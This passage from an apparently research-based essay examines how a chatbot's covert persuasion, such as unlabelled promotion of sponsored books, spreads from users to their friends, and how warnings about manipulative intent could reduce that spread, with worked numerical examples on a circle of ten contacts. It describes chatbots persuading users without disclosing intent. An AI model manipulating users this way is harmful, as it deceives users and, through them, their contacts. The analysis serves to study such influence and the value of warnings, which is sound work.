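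Someone who chose a sponsored book on a chatbot's advice might recommend it to a friend. Most people in the unlabelled persuasion group noticed no bias, so they could only have recommended the book as their own opinion. Even a user who saw the label might not mention it. Salvi and colleagues did not ask whether participants recommended the books they chose, but a paid promotion could easily reach a contact this way as a friend's honest advice.

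The evidence suggests that it matters little whether the friend also hears that the argument came from an AI. In the labelling experiment described earlier, naming an AI as the author changed neither a message's effect nor people's intention to share it. However, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (2026) reports that participants saw a chatbot as less neutral when it was presented as an AI than when the researchers passed it off as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. If that carries over to retelling, an argument might gain a little credibility when a friend repeats it without naming the source. But a friend is rarely neutral either, and people weigh a friend's opinion for other reasons.

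When a user repeats a chatbot's claim, failing to mention that the chatbot was trying to persuade them probably matters more than failing to mention that the claim came from a chatbot, because knowing the intent is what made users resist. "ChatGPT told me" gives the listener little reason for suspicion, while "ChatGPT was trying to talk me into it" might, but users can say this only if somebody told them about the intent.

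An argument tailored to one person could be less persuasive than a generic one when that person repeats it to someone else. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the wrong characteristics had about half the effect of a generic message. Friends tend to be alike, so an argument tailored to a user will usually suit a friend better than those messages suited their recipients, and the user can adapt it to a friend they know well. Still, an operator who wanted an argument to spread might do better with one that appeals to nearly everyone.

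### How a warning might reach the contact anyway

A warning can protect contacts who never see it by making users harder to persuade. If the warning halves the direct effect on users and they pass on the argument as before, it also halves the effect on each contact. With the invented values used earlier, a chatbot that moves its user by 10 points moves each contact by 0.6 of a point. With the warning, it would move the user by 5 points and each contact by 0.3 of a point.

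The protection could be greater where people need encouragement from several contacts. In the circle of ten, a view held by two neighbours spreads to everyone, while a view held by one person goes no further. Suppose a chatbot talks to two neighbours and has a 50 percent chance of persuading each. It persuades both 25 percent of the time, and the expected number of adopters is 3. If a warning halves the chance for each, the chatbot persuades both only about 6 percent of the time, and the expected number of adopters falls by two-thirds, to 1.

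Warnings might also affect whether and how users pass a message on. Carrella and colleagues suggest that a warning could make people less likely to share an ad even if they still find it persuasive, though they did not test this. But someone a chatbot convinces despite a warning may be a more effective advocate, because they can say they knew it was meant to persuade them and still found its case strong.

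A user may pass on the warning itself, which would protect friends who use the same chatbot as well as those who hear its argument second-hand. The lesson about manipulation seems well suited to this, because it worked without details of what the chatbot would argue and a user could repeat it in one sentence. But people lose detail when they repeat things. If "people can set it up to manipulate you" becomes "it's a bit biased sometimes", the friend gets something close to the even-handed warning, which had no detectable effect.
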